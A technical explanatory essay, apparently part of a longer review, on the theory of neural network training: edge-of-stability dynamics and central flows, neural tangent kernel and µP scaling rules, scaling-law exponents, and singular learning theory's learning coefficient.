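On a bowl-shaped loss ½λx², where x is the weight and λ is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9. The weight jumps from one side of the bowl to the other, but after ten steps it is only 35% as far from the bottom as when it started. With a curvature of 21, the multiplier is −1.1, and after ten steps the weight is 2.6 times as far away. The weight moves away from the bottom whenever λ is greater than 2/η, which here is 20.

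A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions. Its sharpness is the largest of these curvatures, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Classical theory guarantees that the loss falls at every step while the sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Researchers naturally assumed that successful training stays below this limit.

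Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained eleven kinds of network on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, using all the examples at every step. They also tried other tasks and a small language model. The sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian) tended to rise, which they called progressive sharpening, until it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate. It then hovered at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.

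One run showed that the learning rate was limiting the sharpness. With the rate set to 2/200, the sharpness stopped rising at about 200. When the rate was cut to 2/300 at step 6,000, the sharpness immediately started rising again, until it reached the new limit of 300.

Keeping the learning rate low enough for stability would make training very slow. When Cohen and colleagues approximated gradient flow on VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Training with a learning rate below 2/2,227.6 would have taken at least 16,622 steps, but at a rate of 0.16 it took 329. They also tested the textbook advice to set the learning rate to one divided by the current sharpness, and a fixed rate that broke this rule did much better. Guarantees that assume a stable learning rate therefore don't cover sensible uses of gradient descent.

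### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Gradient descent diverges on a quadratic bowl when the sharpness is above 2/η, but the two-weight network can keep training. At a perfect solution, its sharpness is a² + b². Suppose the target is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the weights a and b start at 4.6 and 0.2. The output is already 0.92, but the sharpness at the nearby solution is about 21.2, above the limit of 20. The error changes sign at every step, and its size at first grows by about 12% each time. After 26 steps, the size of the error has reached 0.9, and the loss has risen from 0.003 to 0.41.

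Each step also multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²e². This barely changes a² − b² while the error is small, but an error of 0.9 reduces it by 0.8% per step. As the two weights become less unequal, the solutions within reach become less sharp. Their sharpness falls below 20 just after the error peaks, and the error starts to shrink. The instability moves the network to a flatter solution, and training ends with weights near 4.3 and 0.23 and a sharpness of about 18.7.

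Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explain in *Self-Stabilization* why this also happens for much more general losses. Suppose the weights are a distance x from the valley floor along the sharpest direction. The gradient contains a term proportional to x, which changes sign at each jump and cancels out over time. The next term in the expansion is ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness. It has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so every jump pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. The usual analyses stop one order earlier and leave this term out.

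If y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the two quantities approximately follow

x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness's gradient. When y is positive, the oscillation grows. Once x² passes 2α/β, the sharpness falls, y becomes negative, and the oscillation dies down until the sharpness has risen again. The equations have the same form as a classic predator-prey model. In the two-weight network, α is zero at the solution, so one burst of oscillation is enough, but in a larger network α usually stays positive and the bursts repeat.

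Damian and colleagues proved that, under conditions they checked on standard architectures, gradient descent stays close to the path that lowers the loss as fast as possible without letting the sharpness exceed 2/η. The proof assumes that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one direction is unstable.

### Averaging the path

Large networks often oscillate in several directions at once, and the oscillations interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore gave up on predicting each jump and looked for the average path. With one unstable direction, their central flow is

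dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where S is the sharpness, σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation, and t counts steps. They did not have to fit σ² to data. The sharpness stays at 2/η on average, and only one value of σ² makes the push from the oscillations cancel the rise from ordinary descent. A matrix takes the place of σ² when several directions are unstable. If none is, the oscillation term vanishes and gradient flow remains.

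They compared the central flow with real training on six architectures, including convolutional networks, a transformer and Mamba, a newer sequence model. The weights in real training generally stayed close to the central flow, and much closer to it than to gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations in each direction. The evidence is plots of many runs rather than a single accuracy score, but predicting where a network's weights will be after thousands of steps is a demanding test.

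The flow became less accurate at large learning rates, after large spikes, and with cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers and language models normally use. It often did not match the training of networks with ReLU activations, because its derivation needs a smooth loss. The calculations also require so much computing power that all the tests used small networks and datasets. Cohen and colleagues expect similar results at larger scales, since others have observed the edge of stability there, but have not tested this.

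Their derivation was informal. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) looked for a setting in which it becomes exact. He splits the loss into a steep valley and a gentle slope along its floor, with the slope multiplied by a small number ε. The weights then cross the valley at every step, the bursts of oscillation take about 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes about 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.0001, those times are roughly 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε goes to zero, only the central flow remains. Berthier calls his results well-supported conjectures because his method does not prove that the errors stay small, and he notes that the prediction fails on some artificial losses.

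Several rival flows appeared in 2026. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, relate the central flow to their own rod flow, which treats two consecutive positions as the ends of a moving rod. The rod flow averages over the jumps but keeps the bursts, while the central flow averages over both. They derive the two from a formula that *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) introduced for pairs of positions w and w′:

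L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/2η

Its gradient is zero exactly where gradient descent stays at one point or alternates between two. On the quadratic bowl, alternating between x and −x requires 1 − ηλ = −1, so the curvature λ must be 2/η.

*Edge Flow* (2026) compares another such model with the central flow on a convolutional network. Both matched gradient descent on every measure, but their weights stayed closer to each other than to those of the real network. The two models probably share some error that averaging alone doesn't remove.

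### Why the sharpness rises

All of these accounts assume that sharpness keeps rising, but none explains why. The two-weight network suggests one reason. Each weight's effect on the output is proportional to the other weight, so the output becomes more sensitive to both as they grow. If both weights start near zero and the target is 4, the sharpness starts at about 4, dips to 2 when the output is halfway to the target, and ends at 8. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) describes a similar pattern in real networks, with a short dip and then a sustained increase.

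Depth strengthens the effect. When L equal weights are multiplied together, the final sharpness is L·s^(2 − 2/L). For a target of s = 4, the sharpness is 8 with two layers, 32 with four and about 90 with eight. This agrees with the 2021 experiments, in which shallow networks sharpened less. Very wide networks and networks trained on easy tasks also sharpened less.

*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) analyses linear networks of this kind, with one neuron per layer, and bounds the sharpness using a measure of the dataset's difficulty. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), theorists have also proved progressive sharpening in two-layer linear networks. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that in a small nonlinear model, the sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η, if the starting weights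 lie in a narrow range. The sharpness rises there for a different reason, which is that training moves some examples closer to the decision boundary, where the loss curves more.

No proof covers a network like VGG, whose sharpness rose about 350-fold. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that the best-known papers assumed sharpening without giving a mechanism. It proposes that sharpening occurs only if the sharpness at which a model stabilises exceeds its initial sharpness and the effective learning rate leaves room for an increase. The first condition nearly restates what it should explain. There may be no single cause, because the linear network and the ReLU classifier sharpen for different reasons.

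### Random batches and adaptive steps

Engineers almost always train large networks on a small random batch of data at each step, rather than on all of it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from that batch. Adaptive methods such as Adam also adjust the step size for each weight and add momentum by carrying over part of the previous steps.

Momentum without random batches is fairly well understood. It raises the stability limit from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η, where η is the learning rate and β is the share of the previous step that carries over. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the limit is 380 instead of 200. In the 2021 experiments, the sharpness rose to the limit and stopped there.

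The central flow also covers RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. RMSProp takes smaller steps for weights whose recent gradients have been large, and most people assumed that it only adapted to the curvature around it. Cohen and colleagues found that its oscillations also steer it towards flatter regions, where it can take larger steps. When they removed this effect from their equations, the predicted path entered sharper regions and training slowed. Regis and Chewi have since derived flows for Adam itself. In their experiments with AdamW, a common variant, their flow tracked the training of a small network better than a flow without oscillations did. Their equations still describe only training on the full dataset.

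The larger gap in the theory concerns random batches. Under SGD, the sharpness does not always settle, and no one can infer its value from the learning rate. Larger steps and smaller batches tend to lower it. Some theorists have replaced it with "batch sharpness", which accounts for the random direction of each update. Effects found in full-batch training may even reverse with random batches. Momentum allows a higher sharpness in full-batch training, but *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness* finds the opposite effect with random batches. Cohen and colleagues are not sure that SGD oscillates around a smooth path. They suggest that an equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs, even if it cannot predict the weights.

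Explaining generalisation would take much more work even with a central flow for SGD. The existing flow takes the loss as given, without using the fact that it comes from a neural network. It shows that a higher learning rate confines training to flatter regions, but not how that changes what the network learns. The 2021 paper explicitly makes no claim that sharpness affects performance on new data.

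## What changes as networks grow

Calculating the central flow takes too much computing power for large networks, but size can also make the mathematics easier. The share of heads in a million coin tosses is much more predictable than the share in ten, and averages over a layer's neurons likewise become predictable as the layer gets wider. Theorists therefore study the infinite-width limit, in which the number of neurons per layer goes to infinity.

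### How large the first weights should be

Training starts from random weights, whose size the designer has to choose. Suppose a neuron has n inputs, and every input and every weight is 1 or −1 at random. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products. These mostly cancel, so the total is typically about √n in size, which is 10 for 100 inputs and 100 for 10,000. By the central limit theorem, the total divided by √n approaches a bell curve of fixed width as n grows. Weights of size 1/√n therefore keep the total's typical size near 1 in a layer of any width.

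Errors in the size of the initial weights compound from layer to layer. If the weights are twice the recommended size of 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron, the activations double at every layer and are about a million times too large after 20 layers. The ReLU sets about half of the weighted sums to zero, which changes the best size by a constant factor but not its dependence on n. Engineers call the 1/√n rule LeCun initialisation, after a 1998 paper by Yann LeCun and others.

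### The neural tangent kernel

The central limit theorem describes a wide network before training. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) worked out what happens during training by looking at the network's outputs instead of its weights.

Let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ over the training examples. Gradient flow changes each weight in proportion to these errors and to the weight's effect on each output. By the chain rule, the output for any input x then changes at the rate

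df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ)eᵢ

Here K(x, x′) is the neural tangent kernel, the sum over all weights of each weight's effect on f(x) times its effect on f(x′). It measures how much a correction for x′ also moves the output for x. The equation holds for any network under gradient flow, but it's usually not much help because K depends on the weights and so changes during training.

Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width, the starting kernel no longer depends on which random weights the network gets, only on the network's depth, its activation function and the typical size of its starting weights. The kernel also stays constant throughout training.

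A simple network shows why. Let f(x) = (1/√n)(a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)x, with every a starting at 1, half of the b's at 1 and the other half at −1. The output for x = 1 starts at 0, and the target is 1. To reach the target, gradient flow changes the size of each weight by about 1/(2√n), which is 5% for n = 100 and 0.5% for n = 10,000. These small changes are enough because they all push the output in the same direction. With n = 10,000, the kernel K(1, 1) starts at 2 and ends at 2.0001.

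With a constant kernel, the equation for the outputs is linear and easy to solve. Suppose there are two training examples, and the kernel K is 1 between each example and itself and 0.5 between the two. The sum of the two errors shrinks at a rate of 1.5 and their difference at a rate of 0.5. By t = 2, the sum has shrunk to 5% of its initial value and the difference to 37%. A larger dataset also has patterns that the network learns quickly and others it learns slowly. Jacot and colleagues suggest that this is a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the slow patterns, which may be mostly noise.

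If every rate is above zero, training must bring the loss to zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that the rates are all above zero when the inputs lie on a sphere and the activation function is not a polynomial. The loss is still not convex in the weights, but at infinite width this no longer stops training from succeeding. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists can also accurately predict such a network's test error from its kernel and the structure of the data.

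### Lazy training

The disadvantage is that such a network hardly uses its hidden layers to learn. Training changes each hidden activation less as the width grows. Researchers disagree about what a feature is, but according to Simon and colleagues, they all expect feature learning to change the activations for a given input. An infinitely wide network of this kind only recombines the features produced by its random starting weights.

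*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named this behaviour lazy training and showed that it depends on the scale of the output and does not require a wide network. For example, suppose a model has two weights a and b that both start at 1, an output of α(ab − 1), and a target of 1. If α is 1, the product ab must reach 2, so each weight grows by 41%. If α is 100, the product only has to reach 1.01, so each weight grows by 0.5%. Almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough number.

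Chizat and colleagues tested whether laziness does harm. They used a "teacher" network with three hidden ReLU neurons to produce target outputs, and trained a larger "student" network to reproduce them. Large starting weights made the student lazy. In one experiment, with two inputs, 15 examples and 20 student neurons, lazy and non-lazy students both brought the training loss close to zero. The non-lazy student's neurons turned towards the directions of the teacher's three neurons, while the lazy student's neurons barely moved. In another, with 100 inputs, 1,000 examples and 50 student neurons, the test loss rose with the size of the starting weights, then levelled off at the test loss of a model that is linear in its weights.

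A similar gap appeared on the photographs of CIFAR-10. A wide version of the image network VGG-11 scored 89.7% on test images with ordinary training and 61.7% with lazy training. Part of this gap probably comes from slow training, because the lazy network also got only 61.0% of its training images right. Another group's lazy network, designed to avoid this problem, had reached 77.4%, still well short of 89.7%. Fixed features that other researchers had designed or drawn at random did better than either lazy network.

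The neural tangent kernel may still describe some real training. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, in which engineers train a finished language model a little further, is close to lazy.

### The rich limit

Dividing the sum by n instead of √n in the network with weights a and b gives a different infinite-width limit. Each weight then has less effect on the output, so it has to move further. By the time training reaches the target, both weights have grown by 55% in neurons that started with b = 1 and shrunk by 36% in those that started with b = −1. These figures are the same for 100 neurons and for a million, although the learning rate has to rise in proportion to n to keep training equally fast. Training has strengthened the neurons that help and weakened the others, which is a very simple kind of feature learning.

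Theorists call this the rich limit. In 2018, several groups described it for networks with one hidden layer, treating the neurons as interacting particles, and others extended it to deep networks by 2021. Chizat and colleagues compared the two limits by making their student network wider. Dividing its output by the square root of the width gave poor test results as the network grew, while dividing by the width kept the test error near zero.

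The rich limit is more realistic than the lazy one but much harder to solve. Its kernel changes during training, so theorists can usually write down the equations but not find a formula for the solution. Even so, Simon and colleagues report that many theorists share what they call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that a real network roughly approximates an infinite one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Someone could refute it by showing that being finite gives networks a general benefit, beyond saving data and computing power, that they could not get any other way.

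### Learning rates that carry over

The rich limit has a practical use in choosing settings such as the learning rate. Engineers choose these before training, usually by trying many values, but this is too expensive for their largest models. They would prefer to tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one, but in a standard setup this often fails. In *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), widening an image network from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer shifted the best learning rate by roughly a factor of ten.

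The maximal update parameterisation, or µP, is a set of rules for adjusting a network's starting weights and learning rates to its width, so that a training step changes the activations of a wide layer as much as those of a narrow one.

Adam, the usual method for training language models, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. The direction depends on the sign of the weight's input, so all the changes push the neuron's total the same way. If the inputs are h₁ to hₙ, the total changes by about η(|h₁| + … + |hₙ|). Because the terms don't cancel, the change grows in proportion to n instead of √n. To keep it the same at every width, η must be proportional to 1/n.

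The weights that read the network's input are different, because the size of the input does not depend on the width. They keep the same learning rate. The output weights start at a size proportional to 1/n, as in the rich limit, and their learning rate also shrinks as 1/n. An engineer who widens a model 16-fold, from 256 to 4,096, should therefore make these changes:

| Weights | Starting size | Learning rate with Adam |
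|---|---|---|
| From the input to the first hidden layer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Between hidden layers | Divided by 4 | Divided by 16 |
| From the last hidden layer to the output | Divided by 16 | Divided by 16 |

No single learning rate works for every layer. Dividing the rate by 16 everywhere would suit the hidden layers, but the input weights would then learn 16 times too slowly.

Attention needs a correction for a similar reason. It compares two tokens by multiplying two lists of d numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Engineers usually divide the total by √d, which is right if the lists are unrelated. Training makes them related, and the total then grows in proportion to d, so µP divides by d instead.

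Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 13 million weights and copied the settings to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. BERT-large's test loss was 1.683, against 1.731 with previously published settings. When they copied settings without µP, training broke down. They also chose settings for a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 by tuning a 40-million-weight model, which took 7% as much compute as the main training run. The larger model reached a loss of 1.98 on text withheld from training, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. That comparison is less reliable, because the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention and the µP model used more precise arithmetic.

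Some settings don't carry over from small networks to larger ones. The best amount of dropout or weight decay depends on the size of both the model and the dataset, and the best size for the starting weights did not transfer well between models of different depths.

### Deeper networks

Depth needs its own scaling rule because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply each layer's contribution by L^(−α), where L is the number of layers. If the contributions were unrelated, their sum would grow as √L, and α = ½ would keep it stable. If they all pointed the same way, the sum would grow as L, and keeping it stable would require α = 1. With 64 layers, α = ½ divides each contribution by 8, while α = 1 divides it by 64.

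An earlier paper by Yang and others had recommended α = ½ and argued that no α would let settings truly carry over between depths. Dey and colleagues found that settings could carry over with α = 1. The best learning rate then stayed about the same from 2 layers to 128, which it did not with α = ½. In models with 1.9 billion weights, α = 1 needed about 12% less computation than µP alone when each method used its best shape, and 34% less when the models had 179 layers. Dey and colleagues also argue that α = ½ leaves individual layers lazy.

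When each model was trained on the amount of data that makes best use of computing power, performance depended much less on the exact learning rate. Simon and colleagues still consider it unclear which of the two limits is more important to study.

### Could engineers have found these rules without theory?

The LessWrong reviewer thought that engineers could have found rules like µP by experiment or from very simple models. The short derivation for Adam partly supports him, because it uses nothing deeper than the difference between sums whose terms cancel and sums whose terms don't. Yang and colleagues explain the problem using a linear network with one input and one output, where a single training step with standard settings can make the output grow in proportion to the width. Dey and colleagues also cite two largely empirical projects whose rules for width agree with µP.

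Engineers trained networks for decades with default settings that scaled some layers wrongly, and experiments run with the wrong settings can mislead. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that transformers worked best when the width was about 100 times the number of layers, and many later models copied this shape. Dey and colleagues point out that the standard settings put deep models at a disadvantage. With α = 1, even a ratio of about 10 came close to the best result. Theorists have also shown what no finite set of experiments could, that within the family of scaling rules they studied, every rule that keeps training stable and non-trivial leads to either lazy or rich training.

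µP is a practical success for theory, but a modest one. Simon and colleagues compare this kind of work to the Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent without calculating the turbulence. Similarly, µP gives the learning rate for a wide network without describing what the network will learn.

The theory doesn't fully explain why copying settings from a narrow network to a wider one is useful either. If the narrow network already behaved like an infinitely wide one, widening it would bring no benefit. For copying to be useful, the best learning rate must therefore settle at a much smaller width than the network's outputs do. Yang and colleagues describe this as a puzzle. Later researchers have found evidence that a few summary statistics of training settle quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings.

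### Scaling laws

Infinite width alone can't explain how much a larger model improves. An infinitely wide network can fit every example in a fixed dataset exactly, so theorists have to let the network and the dataset grow together. Most of what people know about the improvement comes from experiments, in which the test loss falls as a power of the number of weights, the amount of data or the computing power. Researchers call these patterns neural scaling laws.

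In 2020, Kaplan's group reported that a language model's loss was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of weights, as long as neither data nor computing power limited performance. Multiplying the number of weights by 10 therefore lowers the loss by about 16%, since 10^(−0.076) is about 0.84. Multiplying it by 100 lowers the loss by about 30%, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights.

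Researchers no longer regard 0.076 as a fixed property of language models. One reason is that no model can reach a loss of zero, because a text can often continue in several ways. Suppose the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.52 when a model grows tenfold. This 16% drop gives an exponent of 0.076. But if 1.7 of the loss is unavoidable, the rest has fallen from 1.3 to 0.82, which gives an exponent of 0.2. The same measurements can therefore give very different exponents, depending on whether the unavoidable loss is subtracted first.

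Training choices also matter. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revised earlier advice on dividing computing power between a larger model and more data, and recommended about 20 training tokens per weight. Simon and colleagues report a widespread belief that the exponents come mainly from structure in the data, though the architecture and training algorithm may also affect them. They say no theory can yet predict the exponents reliably across realistic settings.

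### Where the exponents might come from

A theory of scaling laws should explain why the loss follows a power law and, ideally, predict the exponent. The oldest of the main explanations derives the exponent from the dimension of the data. In the earlier approximation of x², doubling the number of neurons halved the spacing between bends and cut the error to a quarter. With d inputs, halving the spacing in every direction takes 2^d times as many pieces, so the error falls as N^(−2/d) and the squared error as N^(−4/d). By this argument, an exponent of 0.076 would mean that the data vary in about 53 independent ways. In principle, one could measure d first and use it to predict the exponent, but there is no agreed way to count the dimensions of text.

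Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns many separate skills, starting with those it needs most often. If the share of tokens that need the *k*-th most common skill is proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*a*), then after a model learns the first *m* skills, the share that needs the others is roughly proportional to 1/*m*^*a*, a power law. With *a* = 1, that remaining share is almost ten times as large after 10 skills as after 100. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that skills of this kind produce scaling laws in several simplified tasks. For real text, there is no agreed list of skills, so it is hard to estimate the value of *a* without using the scaling law it is supposed to predict.

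The skills explanation assumes that the data already contain a power law. Two other results suggest that they don't have to. One traces the scaling law to superposition, because features that share a layer interfere less as the layer gets wider. In the other, models trained on random walks through networks of points followed power laws even when the data had no obvious power law.

Europa Press reports on a model by Alexander Atanasov, Jacob Zavatone-Veth and Cengiz Pehlevan at Harvard that is simple enough to solve completely. It uses ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The researchers show that when data has very many dimensions, the effects of many random fluctuations combine into a few quantities, and that the fluctuations can make learning more stable.

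The earlier example of benign overfitting works in a similar way. Its million useless inputs, each 0.003 or −0.003, have almost the same effect as a ridge penalty of 1,000,000 × 0.003², or 9. With 1,000 examples, this penalty shrinks the useful weight by 9 parts in 1,009, which is why the weight was within about 1% of the right value.

In regression models of this kind and in lazy networks, theorists can calculate the exponent in advance from how the data and the target are spread over different directions. But Cagnetta and colleagues point out that language models learn new features during training, so a theory that assumes fixed features is of limited use for understanding them.

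### Predicting an exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues claim the first theory that predicts exponents for language models trained on natural text. It covers only the effect of more data, for models large enough that their size is not the limit. The argument has three steps:

1. Tokens that are far apart tell us less about each other than neighbouring tokens do. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, random noise has a size of about 1/√P, so correlations are detectable only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
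2. The next token is easier to predict from a longer context. The uncertainty that a longer context could still remove falls as n^(−γ), where n is the number of earlier tokens in use.
3. If the model can use only the detectable distance, the removable part of its loss is proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by older GPT models, the measured values of β and γ are 0.88 and 0.325, which give an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the values are 0.94 and 0.265, which give an exponent of 0.141. Ten times as much data should therefore remove about 35% of the removable loss on TinyStories and 28% on WikiText.

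They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The exponents agreed with the predictions, within the margins of error, over most of the TinyStories measurements and all of the WikiText ones. In a more detailed test, the learning curves for different context lengths largely fell on top of one another after a specific rescaling, as the theory predicts.

The prediction depends partly on trained models. Counting word sequences directly would take far too much text, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. But they compared one model's losses at different context lengths, whereas the prediction is about models trained on different amounts of data. Several architectures also gave similar values of γ.

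The range for WikiText is wide, from about 0.12 to 0.17. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use every token within the detectable distance well. That distance was only a few tens of tokens in these experiments. Leading models can take in more than 100,000 tokens at once, and nobody has checked whether the theory works for them.

### Why predicting the loss does not predict behaviour

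Even a perfect scaling law would leave a lot unknown about what a model will do, because it predicts the loss, which is an average over many tokens. Suppose a task takes 20 correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. When p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the loss on those tokens falls from 0.22 to 0.05, but the chance of completing the task rises from about 1% to 36%. At p = 0.99 it is 82%. If Michaud's group is right about skills, the smooth curve is the sum of many separate gains, and we can't work out from the total which skill the model will learn next.

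A model with a lower loss can still be worse at a particular task. The version of GPT-3 that used µP had a lower loss than the rerun with the original settings. After seeing a few solved examples, it chose plausible endings for short descriptions 72.4% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the rerun. But it guessed the last word of a passage correctly 74.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the rerun.

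Rare behaviour hardly affects the loss. Suppose that at one token in a million, a wrong continuation would do serious harm. If the model's probability of continuing correctly there drops from 99% to 1%, its average loss rises by less than 0.000005, far too little to show up in a scaling law.

Scaling laws also describe performance only on data like the training data, so a scaling law for the pneumonia network would not have predicted its lower score in Indiana.

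## Singular learning theory and the geometry of the loss

Scaling laws use the number of weights to measure a model's size, but that number is a poor guide to how complicated a trained network is. Many settings of the weights give the same function, yet the usual statistical penalties for complexity count every weight. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed in the 2000s, replaces the number of weights with a quantity from algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. It is a good example of what Daubechies thought possible, the use of a framework that pure mathematicians had already built for other reasons.

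### Why counting weights fails

Classical statistics assumes that every setting of a model's parameters makes different predictions, and that the loss rises like a bowl in every direction around the best setting. Statisticians call such a model regular. For a regular model with d parameters and n examples, the complexity penalty is (d/2) log n, where log is the natural logarithm. A common rule for choosing between models adds this penalty to the total loss.

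The two-weight network without its ReLU, which computes abx, is not regular. If the target is 1, every point on the curve ab = 1 is a perfect solution. This curve is at least smooth, so near any point on it we can choose new coordinates in which only one affects the loss, and count only that one.

Now suppose the correct output is always 0. The excess loss is (ab)², up to a constant factor, and the perfect solutions form a cross, the lines a = 0 and b = 0. The lines meet at (0, 0), a singular point, and no smooth change of coordinates removes the crossing. Large networks have many places like this, because a neuron that the network doesn't need is harmless if either its incoming or its outgoing weights are zero.

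To see the effect of the crossing, we can spread the weights evenly over the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1. The share of the square with excess loss below a tolerance ε is πε/4 for the regular loss a² + b², and √ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) for (ab)².

| Tolerance ε | Share of weights for a² + b² | Share of weights for (ab)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

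Watanabe showed that for a very wide class of models, this share shrinks in proportion to ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε goes to zero. Here λ is the learning coefficient and m, a positive whole number, is the multiplicity. The regular loss has λ = 1 and m = 1, while (ab)² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

Finding λ for harder functions requires a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964. It guarantees that, near each point, suitable changes of coordinates turn the excess loss into a product of powers. If a coordinate u appears in the product as u^(2k), and the change of coordinates multiplies areas by u^h, the ratio for that coordinate is (h + 1)/(2k). λ is the smallest of these ratios, and m is the number of coordinates that share it.

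The function (ab)² is already a product, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both weights, so both have the value 1/2. The bowl a² + b² is not a product, but substituting a = u and b = uv turns it into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies areas by |u|. This gives k = 1 and h = 1 for u, so its value is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

### The free energy formula

Watanabe's theory describes a Bayesian learner, which does not settle on one set of weights. It starts with a prior distribution over all of them and updates it by Bayes's rule as data arrive. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data, averaged over the prior, so a lower F means a better model. For large n,

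F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

Here n is the number of examples, L is the average loss on them at the best weights, and log log n is the logarithm of log n. The formula leaves out terms that stop growing as n increases.

The last two terms come from the share of weights with close to the lowest loss. An excess loss of ε multiplies the probability of n examples by e^(−nε), so only weights with an excess loss of around 1/n or less matter. Their share is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), and its negative logarithm is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, up to a constant.

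With a million examples, log n is 13.8 and log log n is 2.6. The complexity penalty is therefore 13.8 for the regular two-parameter model and ½ × 13.8 − 2.6, or about 4.3, for (ab)². Calculating the averages over the square directly gives 14.1 and 5.0, so the omitted terms are small in this example. Nobody knows how large they are for a chatbot.

If the target is 1 instead of 0, the solutions form a smooth curve, λ is still 1/2 but m is 1, and the complexity penalty is 6.9. The same network therefore has a different complexity for different data. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) points out that this causes a practical difficulty, because λ depends on the unknown distribution the data come from. This dependence also distinguishes λ from classical measures of capacity, which describe a whole family of functions regardless of the data.

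A Bayesian learner's expected excess error on new data is approximately λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of training examples. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, while a singular model with as many parameters can have a much smaller λ. Under the theory, a network with a billion weights can therefore generalise as well as a much smaller regular model.

A solution has a lower λ if there is a direction in which the loss rises more slowly than the square of the distance. A direction where it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. Solutions with a low λ are often called "flat", but λ does not measure curvature. The loss 1,000a² + b² is much steeper than a² + b² but has the same λ. In the two-weight network with target 1, the sharpness is 2 at the solution (1, 1) and about 18.7 at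 the solution near (4.3, 0.23), but λ is 1/2 at both. That seems right for a measure of complexity, since both solutions compute the same function.

### Measuring the coefficient near trained weights

Exact values of λ are hard to find. Mathematicians have them for deep linear networks and a few other models, but *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) is still an attempt to find upper bounds at the singular points of networks with one hidden layer. Researchers have to estimate λ for anything larger.

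Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a version of λ for the neighbourhood of one trained solution and a way to estimate it. They start at the trained weights and take many small steps. Each step moves the weights down the gradient on a random batch of data, pulls them back towards the starting point, and adds random noise. The weights wander around the solution, and the estimate is

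t × (average loss while wandering − loss at the trained weights)

where t is n/log n, or about 72,000 for a million examples. The noise is set so that weights with a higher loss by ε turn up less often by a factor of e^(−tε). In a direction where the excess loss is a², its average works out at 1/(2t), and multiplying by t gives 1/2. Where the excess loss is a⁴, the same calculation gives 1/4. These are the amounts that the two kinds of direction should add to λ.

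Even perfect sampling doesn't give the exact value when m is above 1. For (ab)² on the square with a million examples, it would give 0.42 instead of 0.5.

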